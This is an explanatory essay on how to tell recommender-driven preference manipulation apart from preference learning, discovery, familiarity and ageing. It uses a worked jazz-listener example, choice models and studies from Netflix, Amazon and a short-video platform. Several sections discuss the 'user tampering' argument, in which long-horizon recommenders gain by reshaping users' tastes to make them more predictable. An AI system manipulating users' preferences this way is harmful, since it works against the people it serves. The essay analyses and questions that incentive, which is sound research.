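# Telling preference manipulation apart from preference learning and discovery in recommender users

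## What recommenders do and why they are said to change users

A recommender is software that picks the few items a user will see from a very large stock. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples. Critics say that these systems change what people want as well as serving it. This is hard to judge because tastes also change as people age, become familiar with things and find out what they like. A recommender that gets better at predicting a user's preferences can also produce the same record of clicks as one that changes them.

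### How a recommender fills the screen

A slate is the set of items a user sees at one moment. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides producing one into four stages. Moderation removes items that break the platform's rules. Candidate generation quickly and roughly filters the remaining items, which can number in the billions. Ranking scores each item that is left by the value of showing it to this user now. Re-ranking then adjusts the order for other goals, such as variety, since a repetitive feed may hold people's attention today but tire them over a year.

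The ranking number usually comes from predictions about behaviour. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a large Chinese short-video platform whose system predicts how long a user will watch each video and whether they will like or share it. The system combines these predictions using weights that follow the company's business goals, then sends the top 10 to 20 videos to the user's phone. A typical user gets about 400 videos a day and watches about 120 of them for five seconds or more. The platform can observe engagement signals such as views, likes and shares, but it has to guess whether the user valued the video.

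The rule that turns a user's history into the next slate is the policy. In the notation of Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, a user at time *t* has preferences *u*, sees a slate *s* and chooses an item *x*. The policy takes all the slates and choices so far and produces the next slate. The platform has a log of every *s* and *x*, but it never sees *u*. To get from choices back to preferences, someone has to assume a rule by which people choose. A common one is the conditional logit model, which Ie, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems*, set out as follows, where *A* is the slate and *u(j)* is the value of item *j* to the user:

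$$P(j \mid A) = \frac{e^{u(j)}}{\sum_{\ell \in A} e^{u(\ell)}}$$

Under this rule, a click depends on the rest of the slate as well as on the item. Suppose a listener values all ten tracks on a slate equally and always picks one. Jazz gets a tenth of the clicks if one track is jazz and four tenths if four are, even though the listener's taste is the same in both cases.

### The next click and the long run

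A myopic recommender is designed to optimize the user's immediate response to the items it shows. Ie and colleagues at Google and YouTube wrote in 2019 that most practical recommenders were myopic. They instead used reinforcement learning, which trains a system to increase its total reward over a sequence of actions. They tested it live on the YouTube homepage and reported more engagement than with the myopic system.

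Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, give a concrete example from music, a recommender trained on logged listening data. Each recommended track earns 1 point for a like, plus up to 0.1 points for the fraction the listener played. The system maximizes the sum of points over the session, with a track's points multiplied by 0.9 for each step into the future. A like ten tracks from now counts for about 0.35 of a like now. A track that earns no points can still be the best choice if it raises the scores of enough later tracks.

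In practice the line between the two kinds of system is blurred. Pinterest wants users to come back, but Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* that return visits are rare, delayed and hard to attribute to any one recommendation. They therefore looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts a later return. Saving images and following one image to related ones predicted it, but light browsing across many topics did not, once they accounted for how many images the user had been shown. Pinterest now trains ordinary ranking models on these early signs in its home feed, search and notifications, without reinforcement learning. Matveev and colleagues point to the opposite case, in which two deployed systems, OneRec and OxygenREC, use reinforcement learning only to align their output with a ranking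 model. Anyone examining a system should therefore ask what quantity its training maximized and over what span of time, rather than rely on the name of the method.

### The argument that long-run training favours changing the user

The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the argument famous in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell held that an algorithm built to maximize clicks does best by making its users more predictable, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) generalized the argument in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. A recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. The users can change as a group even if no individual does, because a site can drive away the people it predicts badly. Kasirzadeh and Evans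 (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, applied the argument to reinforcement learning and named the result "user tampering".

Suppose a video site makes one suggestion a day for 90 days to a user who clicks on 30% of comedy clips and 10% of chess videos. Suppose also that a month of daily chess would raise the chess figure to 60%. Daily comedy would get 27 clicks on average. Daily chess would get 3 in the first month and 36 in the next two, for a total of 39. A myopic system compares 30% with 10% on the first day and offers comedy. A system trained on the 90-day total will offer chess if it finds the better policy, even if nobody at the company intended to change the user's preferences.

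The argument assumes that suggestions can move a taste that far, and that the new taste is easier to serve than the old one. Carroll and colleagues give two reasons why the second assumption might hold. There may be more content for some tastes than for others, and people with strong tastes may engage more than people with mild ones. But the recommender would also get the 39 clicks if the user had been someone who enjoys chess all along and needed a month of videos to find that out. The reward is the same in both cases, so the same incentive applies to helping people discover things and to manipulating them.

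### An incentive is not yet an effect

Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions. An incentive is present when some behaviour would raise the system's score. It is revealed when the system would learn that behaviour, given enough capacity and training. It is pursued when the system behaves that way. Myopic training can keep an incentive hidden because it ignores later effects on users, and a system may not pursue even a revealed incentive if the behaviour is too hard to learn. Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise treat the possibility of learning to tamper as necessary but not sufficient for tampering. By their definition, a system exploits tampering only if it would, in some situation, recommend something different from what the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences. Nobody can observe that world to check a live platform. Both teams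 did get systems to pursue the incentive in simulation, but with users they had built to be changeable.

Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence on real users "has yet to be measured". In a 2021 Effective Altruism Forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff doubted that current systems did what Russell described, arguing that changing people is difficult and that a system would gain little from it compared with showing them what they already click on. One commenter offered a simpler explanation for extreme political content, which is that systems show it because people already click on it, and any radicalization is a by-product. The commenter proposed a test in which a system chooses between an item that users are likely to click and a less clickable one that polarizes those who do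 click. The system would sometimes choose the second item if Russell is right, but never if the simpler explanation is correct.

The user ends up radicalized under the simpler account too. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about myopic systems in general, which can shift users in undesirable directions without any long-run incentive. Evidence about how a company trained its system therefore cannot replace evidence about its users, whether or not it shows such an incentive.

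### Preference, belief, mood, habit and behaviour

Kasirzadeh and Evans use "preferences", "opinions", "beliefs" and "interests" interchangeably. That does little harm in a proof about incentives, but judging whether a person's taste has changed requires more precise terms. A preference, or taste, is how much a person values different kinds of content, while a belief is about how things are. Someone who thinks all jazz is slow may start playing it after hearing a fast record, because their belief about jazz has changed but their taste for fast music has not. Moods are temporary, and *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects findings that hunger, arousal and scarcity alter what people find desirable at the moment. People can also choose something out of habit without liking it much, as when a commuter plays whatever comes first.

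Platforms record users' behaviour, but the same behaviour can come from different preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicks because she is interested in politics, and Bob clicks because his friends are in the photographs. Their records match until the site offers an article on federal politics, which Alice is more likely to read than Bob.

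Some researchers define preference more broadly. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, define it as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about liking or disliking, including emotions and habits. They also stress that behaviour and preference cause each other, so behaviour often comes before preference. The narrower meaning used here is useful because it separates complaints that need different evidence. For example, a service that has got someone into the habit of listening until two in the morning may have harmed them, but that habit is not a change in their taste in music.

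### The jazz listener and the rival explanations

In an invented example, a listener on a music service starts out giving 5% of their clicks to jazz. Three months later the share is about 40%, and someone alleges that the recommender manipulated the listener into the change. At least seven explanations fit those two numbers.

- The feed changed. The service put more jazz on the slates, and the listener went on choosing as before.
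- The system learned. The listener liked jazz from the start, the service had underestimated this, and its estimate improved.
- Jazz became familiar, and the listener came to like it through repeated hearing.
- The listener matured. Tastes move with age and stage of life, and this one was on its way to jazz.
- The listener made a discovery, finding out by experience that jazz was something they enjoy.
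- Something happened outside the service, such as a new friend or a film with a good soundtrack.
- The service manipulated the listener, changing the taste by an objectionable route. Which routes count as objectionable is disputed.

Several of these explanations can be true at once, and some depend on others. A listener can hardly discover jazz on the service unless the feed contains some. If the service's estimate improves, more jazz appears on the slates, and the listener may then grow to like it through familiarity. Choosing jazz may also strengthen the taste for it. Kanwal and Tran report that people often value an option more after picking it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain, as it might well be in someone who had barely heard any jazz. A recommender can cause a new taste through familiarity or discovery as well as through manipulation, so proving that it caused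 the taste does not prove that it manipulated the listener.

An experiment analysed by Luo and colleagues shows how easily a change in the system can be mistaken for a change in the users. For a week in 2022, a Chinese platform promoted short videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it raised the videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users, stopping for each user once they had received one. Late-night use in this group rose 14.75% above that of the control group and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Someone who saw only these usage figures might conclude that the campaign had given people a taste for late-night video.

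Luo and colleagues split the number of videos played in each category into the number the system recommended and the fraction of those that users played. Recommendations had shifted most towards categories that celebrity fans already watched. The fraction played rose in nearly every category, and the rise was not significantly related to celebrity content. Luo and colleagues conclude that the reminders revealed an existing interest that the system had underestimated, and that the system then chose better videos. They are probably right, but the fraction played would also have risen if people had simply grown fonder of the app. The researchers cite flat live-stream viewing as evidence against this explanation but concede that they cannot fully rule it out.

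The jazz listener's case has no control group and only two numbers, so anyone judging it has to work in steps. The first step is to check whether only the slates changed, because if so, there is no shift in taste to explain.

1. Did the listener's taste for jazz change, or only the feed or the system's estimate of the listener?
2. How much of a real change could familiarity, maturation or discovery account for?
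3. What is the baseline, meaning the course that the listener's preferences would have taken under some stated alternative, such as no recommender or a random one?
4. How far did preferences under the recommender depart from that baseline?
5. Did the departure come about through manipulation, or through learning and discovery?
6. Does any fact settle whether a change of that kind is legitimate, or does the answer depend on whose standards the judge applies?

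People who build recommenders also have to work out how to train a system to avoid unwanted shifts in preferences without preventing the listener from discovering jazz.

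## Checking that the taste changed, and not the feed or the system's guess

Jazz rose from 5% to about 40% of the jazz listener's clicks in three months. To infer the listener's taste from those figures, we need to know how much jazz the service was showing at each date. With that information, a choice model can estimate from the clicks how much the listener values jazz.

### Turning clicks into values

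Carroll and colleagues use a version of the conditional logit model that deals with kinds of content instead of single items. If the listener values every jazz track equally, each one adds the same amount to the total for jazz, so the total grows with the number of jazz tracks on the slate. The chance of a click on category *k* is then proportional to its share of the slate, *s*, times the exponential of its value, *v*:

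$$P(k) = \frac{s_k\, e^{\beta v_k}}{\sum_m s_m\, e^{\beta v_m}}$$

The number β sets how closely the listener's choices follow their values. At β = 0 they pick from the slate at random, and at a high β they almost always pick their favourite kind.

If we take β as 1 for now and assume that everything on the slate other than jazz is pop, the odds of a jazz click equal the odds of jazz on the slate times *e* to the power of the gap in value (jazz minus pop). If the first slates were 10% jazz, the slate odds were 1 to 9. The listener gave jazz 5% of their clicks, so the click odds were 1 to 19. Dividing the click odds by the slate odds gives 9/19, or 0.47. The natural logarithm of that is −0.75, so the listener valued jazz about 0.75 below pop.

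Now suppose that after three months the service has raised jazz to 60% of the slate. Jazz's odds on the slate are then 1.5, and multiplying by the same 0.47 gives 0.71, or 42% of clicks. The observed figure of about 40% is therefore what this listener would have produced with no change in taste. A higher figure would imply a shift. For example, if jazz had reached 60% of clicks, matching its share of the slate, the gap would have closed from −0.75 to 0.

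The same 40% would mean something else on a different slate:

| Jazz on the slate after three months | Jazz clicks expected from the old taste | Gap implied by 40% jazz clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | +1.79 |
| 30% | 17% | +0.44 |
| 60% | 42% | −0.81 |

These estimates are rough when there are few clicks. If the first 5% came from 5 jazz clicks out of 100, the 95% margin of error around −0.75 is about ±0.9. That range includes 0, so a listener who liked jazz and pop equally could have produced the same clicks by chance. With 1,000 clicks, the margin shrinks to about ±0.3.

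The early clicks also count against the idea that the listener had loved jazz all along and the service had missed it. Someone who valued jazz 0.75 above pop would have given it about 19% of their clicks when it filled 10% of the slate. This listener gave it 5%, so they were passing over the jazz they were shown. But the service may have been offering jazz they didn't like. The model's value for "jazz" is an average over the jazz tracks on the slates. If the service began with smooth jazz and later found the bebop that the listener had always enjoyed, the estimate would rise even though the listener's taste hadn't changed.

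### Stronger tastes and less random choices

Clicks depend on β and the gap only through their product. A listener with a β of 1 and a gap of −0.75 behaves like one with a β of 3 and a gap of −0.25. More data does not help distinguish them, because both would click in the same proportions on any slate.

The listener who gives jazz 60% of their clicks on a slate that is 60% jazz may have come to like jazz as much as pop. Or they may have started using the service as background noise and tapping whatever is nearest, in which case β has dropped to 0 and the clicks match the slate whatever their taste. A fall in β can shrink a gap to zero but cannot reverse it. If jazz got 75% of the clicks on that slate, the product would be +0.69, which carelessness could not explain.

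In their simulation, Carroll and colleagues made β depend on taste, with a value of 1 around one taste and 4 around another, so some users were much more predictable than others. With a gap of −0.75 and a slate that is 10% jazz, a β of 1 gives 5% jazz clicks and a β of 4 gives about 0.6%. An analyst who assumed a constant β would conclude that the listener with a β of 4 disliked jazz four times as much as the other. A recommender could therefore make someone more predictable without changing their tastes, if they only became more consistent in acting on them.

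Carroll and colleagues argue that analysts almost have to assume a choice rule, though learning it from the data would be better. The standard method for jointly learning hidden states and the rule linking them to behaviour requires that the states change linearly and that the analyst know how many dimensions they have. Neither condition is likely to hold for people. In their simulation, a wrong choice rule predicted users' later choices less accurately, so an analyst can use predictive accuracy to reject bad rules. But the analyst can't use it to distinguish a high β with a small gap from a low β with a large one, because both predict the same clicks.

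### An experiment on prominence at Netflix

The slate calculation also treats every position alike, although people look at the top of a page more than the bottom. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, added position to a choice model of Netflix viewing. Most of the team worked at Netflix, and they used 35 days of data from about two million American users in early 2025. In their model, a title's value to a user is a taste term plus a bonus for prominence. The bonus differs between the large banner at the top of the homepage, the first 25 places and the first 100. Watching nothing is also an option, with a value fixed at 0. The model can therefore detect a general loss of interest in Netflix, whereas the jazz listener's gap would stay the same if they lost interest in jazz and pop equally.

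Netflix shows titles to the people most likely to want them, so prominence and taste are correlated. Zielnicki and colleagues separated the two using the random variation that the recommender introduces in order to learn. They tested this method in a five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix made one kind of content, such as films or unscripted shows, more prominent by giving it places that would have gone to a random selection of other titles. Because Netflix assigned users at random, the groups began with the same tastes on average, and differences in viewing came from the changed homepage.

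When the less prominent titles lost viewers, the team then measured what fraction of the loss went to each of the other titles and what fraction went to watching nothing. They fitted the model to the control group alone and used it to predict these fractions for the eight treated groups. The predicted and measured fractions had a correlation of 0.86. A logit model with a bonus for prominence can therefore predict fairly well how viewing responds to a change of feed, at least on Netflix.

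The model also shows that one can infer little from people watching what a service recommends. Zielnicki and colleagues compared a user who gets a recommendation for a title with an average user who does not. The first is much more likely to watch it, but 51.3% of the difference arises because that user was already keener on the title. Only 6.8% is the effect that a recommendation would have on anyone, although that effect is enough to triple the average user's chance of watching. The remaining 41.9% arises because Netflix recommends titles to the people whose viewing a recommendation raises most.

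None of this shows that anyone's taste changed over the five weeks. The model's taste term summarises what the user has watched. If someone watches a documentary because it was displayed prominently, their estimated taste for documentaries may rise whether the film gave them a new interest or revealed an old one. The team write that they were more interested in modelling how preferences evolve than in separating the effect of past choices on later ones from lasting differences between people. The experiment cannot show whether tastes changed either, because the groups chose from different homepages throughout. To detect a change in taste, one would have to give all the groups the same homepage afterwards and compare what they chose.

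### When the system's guess improves

A service's profile of a user is an estimate, and errors in it affect what the user sees. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) explains why services may underserve minority tastes even if they are trying to please everyone. In Haupt's model, the service gets a noisy signal of which of two types each user is, then shows the content more likely to suit them. An ambiguous signal probably came from someone in the majority, because there are more of them, so the service shows majority content. Haupt proves that if the noise affects both types symmetrically, the share of users who get minority content never exceeds the minority's share of users.

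Suppose that 10% of listeners are jazz fans and the rest are pop fans. The service places each listener on a line where jazz fans belong at 0 and pop fans at 1, with normally distributed errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, Haupt's formula implies that about 46% of the jazz fans get jazz. If more data cuts the standard deviation to 0.25, 93% of them do. Jazz listening among jazz fans would double without a change in anybody's taste. This result is theoretical, and Haupt doesn't test it on real users. It also depends on the errors being symmetric. If they are lopsided, the share of all listeners who get jazz could be anything from 0 to 20%.

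The sleep-reminder campaign that Luo and colleagues analysed may be a real case of a service correcting such an error. The campaign boosted only one video per user at most. About 18% of the treated group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the control group. Users who never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. showed no effect, as expected if the boost worked as designed. Yet the treated group's feeds were still different in the eight weeks after the boost ended.

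Luo and colleagues attribute this to a feedback loop in how recommenders learn. A system that estimates a user has little interest in celebrities shows them few celebrity videos, so it collects little evidence against that estimate. Forcing one such video into the feed produced a response the system would not otherwise have recorded, which let it revise its estimate.

The feed can explain about nine tenths of the rise in gaming's share of viewing after the campaign. Over the following eight weeks, gaming's share of the videos that treated users watched was 4.32% higher than in the control group, and its share of the videos that the system recommended was 3.89% higher.

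This platform also allows a cleaner measure than a music service that shows ten tracks on a screen. It plays one video at a time, so users decide about every video. The fraction they watch therefore does not depend on what else is on the slate, though it still depends on how well the system picks the videos.

Parts of the evidence for relearning are weak. The researchers could not see the system's estimates and had to infer them from the feed. They expected the largest changes among users who had previously received a moderate amount of celebrity content, since the system had the most to learn about them. The changes did appear largest in this group, at 1.1% and 1.7%, but the differences from other users were not statistically significant. Celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.58% in the feed after the campaign, far less than games did, which is odd if the system had discovered an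 appetite for celebrities. Control users' feeds may also have shifted, because the system learns from everyone, which would make the measured effects too small.

### Ratings and surveys

A click shows what someone expected to like. People can regret their choices, as many one-star Amazon reviews from confirmed buyers show. Asking people after they have heard or watched something seems to measure taste more directly, but their answers depend partly on what the service has told them.

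In *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022), Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues review experiments they began publishing in 2013. They secretly raised or lowered an item's predicted rating, showed it to people, and then asked for their own rating on a scale of one to five stars. Moving the prediction by one star moved people's own ratings by about 0.35 stars in the same direction. The effect appeared with films, television shows, songs and jokes. It appeared even when people had just finished watching, so poor memory cannot be the whole explanation.

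The effect also appeared when people were spending money, so careless rating does not fully explain it. In another experiment, participants could buy songs at a price they named, and an extra star in the predicted rating raised what they would pay by almost 20%, even after they had listened to a sample. Adomavicius and colleagues tried seven ways of displaying the predictions. Graphical displays reduced the effect compared with numbers, but none of the seven removed it. Lists of recommended items without ratings produced no detectable effect, which suggests that the displayed ratings cause it.

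A service that learns about its users can therefore produce what looks like a change in taste. Suppose it displays predicted ratings, and its prediction for the jazz listener rises from 2.5 stars to 4.5 as its estimate improves. If the effect grows in proportion, the higher prediction alone will raise the listener's own ratings of jazz by about 0.7 stars. Those ratings will then appear to confirm the new estimate. It is hard to say whether the listener has come to like jazz more. The willingness to pay suggests that more has changed than the ratings people give, but there is little research on whether the effect lasts even a day, and a change that disappeared overnight would hardly count as a preference shift.

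Another weakness of ratings is that people rate what they have chosen to consume, and recommenders influence that choice. As a service gets better at picking jazz for the listener, it will stop playing tracks they would have rated badly. Their average rating for jazz will rise even if they would give each track the same score as before. A survey can avoid this by asking about tracks the service did not choose.

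### How hard it is to leave a category

Barrier-to-Exit measures how much effort a user needs to show a recommender that their preferences have changed. Its inventors tested it on MovieLens, a non-commercial film site. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 to test the theory that companies profit from making users' tastes harder to change.

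Rystrøm first calculated a score for each user, category and quarter by multiplying each rating by how well the book fits the category (from 0 to 1) and adding up the results. A user's normal range in a category is their recent average score plus or minus two standard deviations. When a user's score goes above this range and later falls below it, Rystrøm counts that as a change of preference. The barrier is the sum of the scores in between that stayed within the range. Someone who raves about thrillers, keeps rating them for three years and then drops them has a higher barrier than someone who drops them after six months.

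The barrier rose by about 1.8% a year, or roughly 43% over the two decades. Rystrøm concluded that it had become harder for the users studied to change their preferences, but said the study had found no "smoking gun" for manipulation. That caution is justified, because the data contain ratings but no recommendations, and purchases and browsing probably influence Amazon's recommendations more than ratings do. The barrier could also have risen because the books, the customers or their reviewing habits changed.

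The measure also depends on how many ratings people give. In Rystrøm's model, doubling the number of ratings is associated with a barrier about 53% higher, which is more than the whole increase over twenty years. Rystrøm adjusted for this, but the adjustment does not fix another problem. The underlying score adds up ratings from one to five, so five one-star reviews of thrillers count as much as one five-star review. A reader who hates a genre but keeps rating it will therefore appear to like it.

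Of about 15 million people who had rated books, the analysis kept about 51,000 who had rated more than 20 and whose scores had crossed the range from top to bottom. No barrier can be calculated for someone who never left a category, so if Amazon had trapped some readers completely, they would be missing from the results.

### Checks for each measure

Each of these measures can change for reasons other than taste, and the table gives a way to test for those reasons. The check on the service's profile adapts an idea from Carroll and colleagues, who train a model to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices.

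| Measure | What to check | Sign of a change in taste |
|---|---|---|
| Share of clicks | Get the slates as well as the clicks, allow for position, and calculate the gap for each month. | The gap moves by more than its margin of error. |
| Gap from a choice model | Calculate gaps for other kinds of music too. A fall in β would normally shrink them all. | The jazz gap moves while the others stay put, or it changes sign. |
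| Fraction of shown items played | Include some tracks picked at random from the category at both dates. | The listener plays more of the random tracks. |
| The service's profile of the user | Estimate the user's early taste again, using their later choices as well. | The early estimate for jazz stays low. |
| Ratings and survey answers | Use a fixed list of tracks, hide all predicted and average ratings, and ask again after some weeks. | Scores for the same tracks rise and stay up. |
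| Barrier-to-Exit | Replace summed ratings with averages, compare people who rate equally often, and count those who never left. | None on its own, because a loyal reader and a trapped one can have the same barrier. |

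## Accounting for familiarity, maturation and discovery

Suppose the checks show that the jazz listener's taste did change, closing the gap between jazz and pop from −0.75 to 0. To work out how much of that change familiarity, maturation and discovery can each explain, we need to know how strong each effect is and how it develops over time.

### Familiarity and boredom

The mere exposure effect is the tendency to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. In a common two-process account, people warm to a thing as they get used to it and tire of it when they encounter it too often, so liking rises and then falls in an inverted U.

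In *Discovery Dynamics*, Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022) looked for this curve in the logs of a large streaming service. They took seven albums released on the same day in November 2021 and kept the roughly 125,000 users who encountered at least one of the albums' 124 tracks 40 times within two months. They counted a play of 30 seconds or more as a sign of interest. Interest rose over the first few repetitions and then declined, and their fitted curve peaks at the twelfth exposure. For 30 classic rock albums that most users probably knew already, interest only declined.

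On the fitted curve, the chance of a 30-second play rises only slightly, from about 79% at the second exposure to 79.5% at the twelfth, then falls to roughly 75% by the fortieth. The curve fits the data imperfectly, and most people who encounter a new song 40 times in two months are fans with little room to like it more. A newcomer to jazz could show a larger rise. Interest also rose and fell more sharply among users aged 21 and under than among older users.

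Earlier research on sound is mixed. Sguerra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 268 curves by Montoya and others, which found the inverted U for most kinds of stimulus but the opposite shape for sounds. They also cite a review in which 50 of 57 music studies fitted the inverted U. That review used a loose criterion, because it counted studies that found only a rise or only a fall as showing one side of the curve.

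These findings mostly concern single songs, whereas the jazz listener came to like a whole genre. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that comes closer to the jazz case. People saw pictures of invented products with different proportions, and each extra exposure to a given proportion raised its rating by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. When the pictures drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was, the gain fell to 0.03 points. Liking can therefore spread to a feature that several items share, though a product's shape is a much simpler feature than jazz.

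### Three rules for how taste moves

Curmei and colleagues turned three psychological effects into rules that a simulation can run. A user's taste is a list of numbers *p*, one for each feature of the content, and an item is a matching list *x*. The user's rating *r* is the sum of the products of each pair of numbers, plus random noise. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast taste changes.

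Under mere exposure, every item pulls taste towards itself:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,(x_t - p_t)$$

With γ at 0.1, each jazz track moves the listener's taste a tenth of the remaining distance toward jazz, so ten in a row cover 65% of the original distance. Pop tracks move it back toward pop, so on a feed of 60% jazz and 40% pop, the listener's taste would end up hovering around that mixture.

Operant conditioning is the tendency to repeat what brings a reward and avoid what brings a penalty. In the second rule the reward is a pleasant surprise:

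$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,|s_t|\,\big(\mathrm{sgn}(s_t)\,x_t - p_t\big)$$

The surprise *s* is the latest rating minus a weighted average of earlier ones, passed through an arctangent to limit its size. (The paper prints the subtraction the other way round, but its explanation requires this order.) A jazz track that beats expectations pulls the listener's taste towards jazz, and a disappointing one pushes it away.

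Hedonic adaptation is the fading of a change in happiness as people return to their usual level. The third rule draws taste back to a fixed baseline, whatever the service plays:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \gamma\,(\bar{p} - p_t)$$

In experiments that Curmei and colleagues review, happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute of listening. Happiness with a sticker that students had chosen fell by 4.5 points over three days. Both drops are large for such short periods, but they may reflect passing boredom with one object more than a change in taste.

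The rules produce very different results once a recommender responds to the user. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always showed the item with the highest predicted rating moved the user's taste toward that item and kept it there. Under conditioning, the same recommender produced cycles. Each pleasant surprise strengthened the taste until expectations caught up, and then a slight disappointment started a decline to near indifference. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological research reporting such cycles, and treat the cycles as a prediction that could count against their rule.

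They tested everything in simulation and do not claim that the rules fit real users. The streaming data already suggest a mismatch. If one song keeps playing, mere exposure and adaptation, even combined, move taste steadily towards a resting point, so they cannot produce the peak seen in those data at the twelfth exposure. Conditioning can produce a rise and fall, but through disappointed expectations rather than boredom.

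In one simulation, they built a recommender that showed only items in the direction the user's taste had just moved. With users who followed the mere exposure rule, it achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than a standard recommender. A listener whose record shows them moving through new genres may therefore be exploring, or may be following a feed that keeps pushing them onwards.

### Experience and age

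People's tastes also mature as they gain experience with a kind of product. McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *From Amateurs to Connoisseurs*, studied this in 15 million ratings of beer, wine, food and films, from datasets that each spanned at least ten years. They fitted a separate rating predictor for each of five levels of experience and used an algorithm to assign every review to a level. Reviewers could move up at their own pace, start at the top or never reach it, but they could not move down.

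This model predicted a random sample of ratings with 17% less squared error than one that ignored time, and 13% less than the next-best model, in which the whole community changed together. Dividing each reviewer's history into equal periods brought only a modest improvement. Two reviewers at the same level rated things alike even if they wrote years apart, so a reviewer's level was more useful than the date for predicting ratings. Reviewers moved through the levels at different speeds.

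On the site RateBeer, the most and least experienced reviewers differed by up to half a star out of five on the same beer. Beginners gave higher ratings than experts to almost all lagers, and experts gave higher ratings to almost all strong ales. But experience mostly strengthened opinions that beginners already held. Experts gave lower ratings to beers that everyone disliked and higher ratings to beers that everyone liked. McAuley and Leskovec found a lack of products that one group liked and the other disliked. If jazz is similar, experience could turn a mild liking into a strong one more easily than it could turn dislike into liking. These findings are averages over many reviewers, though, so an individual could still change their mind.

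Experts were also easier to predict. On the wine site CellarTracker, the prediction error at the highest experience level was less than half that at the lowest. Russell argues that a system that maximizes clicks would make its users more predictable, but reviewers also grow more predictable as they gain experience. An investigator who finds that a service's users have become more predictable should therefore compare them with people who gained as much experience elsewhere.

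The researchers call whatever rises from level to level "experience", which could include familiarity or learning what other reviewers admire. Reviewers who rose slowly were also more likely to leave, so the comparison is partly between people who stayed and people who left.

Age changes listening habits over much longer periods. In *Soundtracks of Our Lives*, Golubovikj, Ferwerda and colleagues (2025) used records from Last.fm, which logs what people play on services such as Spotify. The data covered more than 40,000 users and 542 million plays over 15 years, according to the University of Gothenburg's *We get less favourite songs as we age*. Young listeners followed current popular music. Listening broadened as people became adults, then narrowed and grew more individual, and older listeners often returned to the songs of their youth.

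Krumhansl (2017), in *Listening Niches across a Century of Popular Music*, likewise found that people preferred the music of their late adolescence and early adulthood. The preference was stronger among older participants, which could reflect their age or their generation. *Revisiting the musical reminiscence bump* describes a study in which people listed their favourite films, books and records and said when they first came across them. The review reports that records showed the largest peak between the ages of 11 and 25.

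Three months is too short for ageing alone to be a good explanation of why the gap closed. A listener of 19 may have been more open to jazz than one of 60, but something still had to lead the younger listener to it. The Last.fm records also don't show how taste develops without recommenders, because many of the plays came from services that had them.

### Discovery as estimation

The jazz listener may also have had the same taste throughout and been wrong about it. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer in this position. True tastes *b* never change. The consumer has estimates *b̂* and acts on them. Each experience is a bundle *x*, which can be a set of goods or one product with several attributes, and the consumer notices only how much they enjoyed the whole bundle. They then choose the estimates that best fit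 all their experiences so far by least squares, meaning the estimates with the smallest total squared error. Della Lena and colleagues show that this amounts to a simple correction after each experience:

$$\hat{b}_{\text{new}} = \hat{b} + \frac{W x}{1 + x^{\top} W x}\,\big(u - x^{\top}\hat{b}\big)$$

The term in brackets is the surprise, which is the enjoyment *u* minus the enjoyment the consumer expected. The matrix *W* depends on past bundles. Its diagonal entries give the uncertainty about each attribute, and its off-diagonal entries describe how errors in one attribute's estimate correlate with errors in another's.

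Suppose that the two attributes are jazz and singing. The listener's true values are (2, 0), so they love jazz and are indifferent to singing, but they believe the values are (1, 1). Suppose also that they have heard one instrumental jazz record and one song without jazz, which makes *W* the identity matrix. If we ignore random noise from now on, the next record has these effects:

| Next record | Expected enjoyment | Actual enjoyment | New estimates |
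|---|---|---|---|
| Jazz with singing, (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | (1, 1) |
| Instrumental jazz, (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | (1.5, 1) |
| Twice as much jazz, with singing, (2, 1) | 3 | 4 | (1.33, 1.17) |

Jazz with singing is as good as the listener expected, because they underrate the jazz by as much as they overrate the singing. They therefore learn nothing from such records, however often the service plays them. The first instrumental jazz record gives them a surprise of 1 and halves their error about jazz. If they keep hearing instrumental jazz, the error shrinks to a third of its original size, then a quarter, and so on.

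How far one record corrects the estimates depends on which records the listener has already heard. If the listener had also heard one jazz record with singing, the instrumental record would move the estimates to (1.4, 0.8). Both estimates would improve, because liking the jazz more than expected implies that the singing had contributed less to the listener's enjoyment of the earlier record.

The listener's taste stays at (2, 0) throughout the example, but their clicks will change because people choose by what they think they like. In a choice model fitted to those clicks, the estimated value of jazz would rise. The gap of −0.75 at the start may therefore have measured a mistaken belief about jazz, even if the analyst had the slates and did every calculation correctly.

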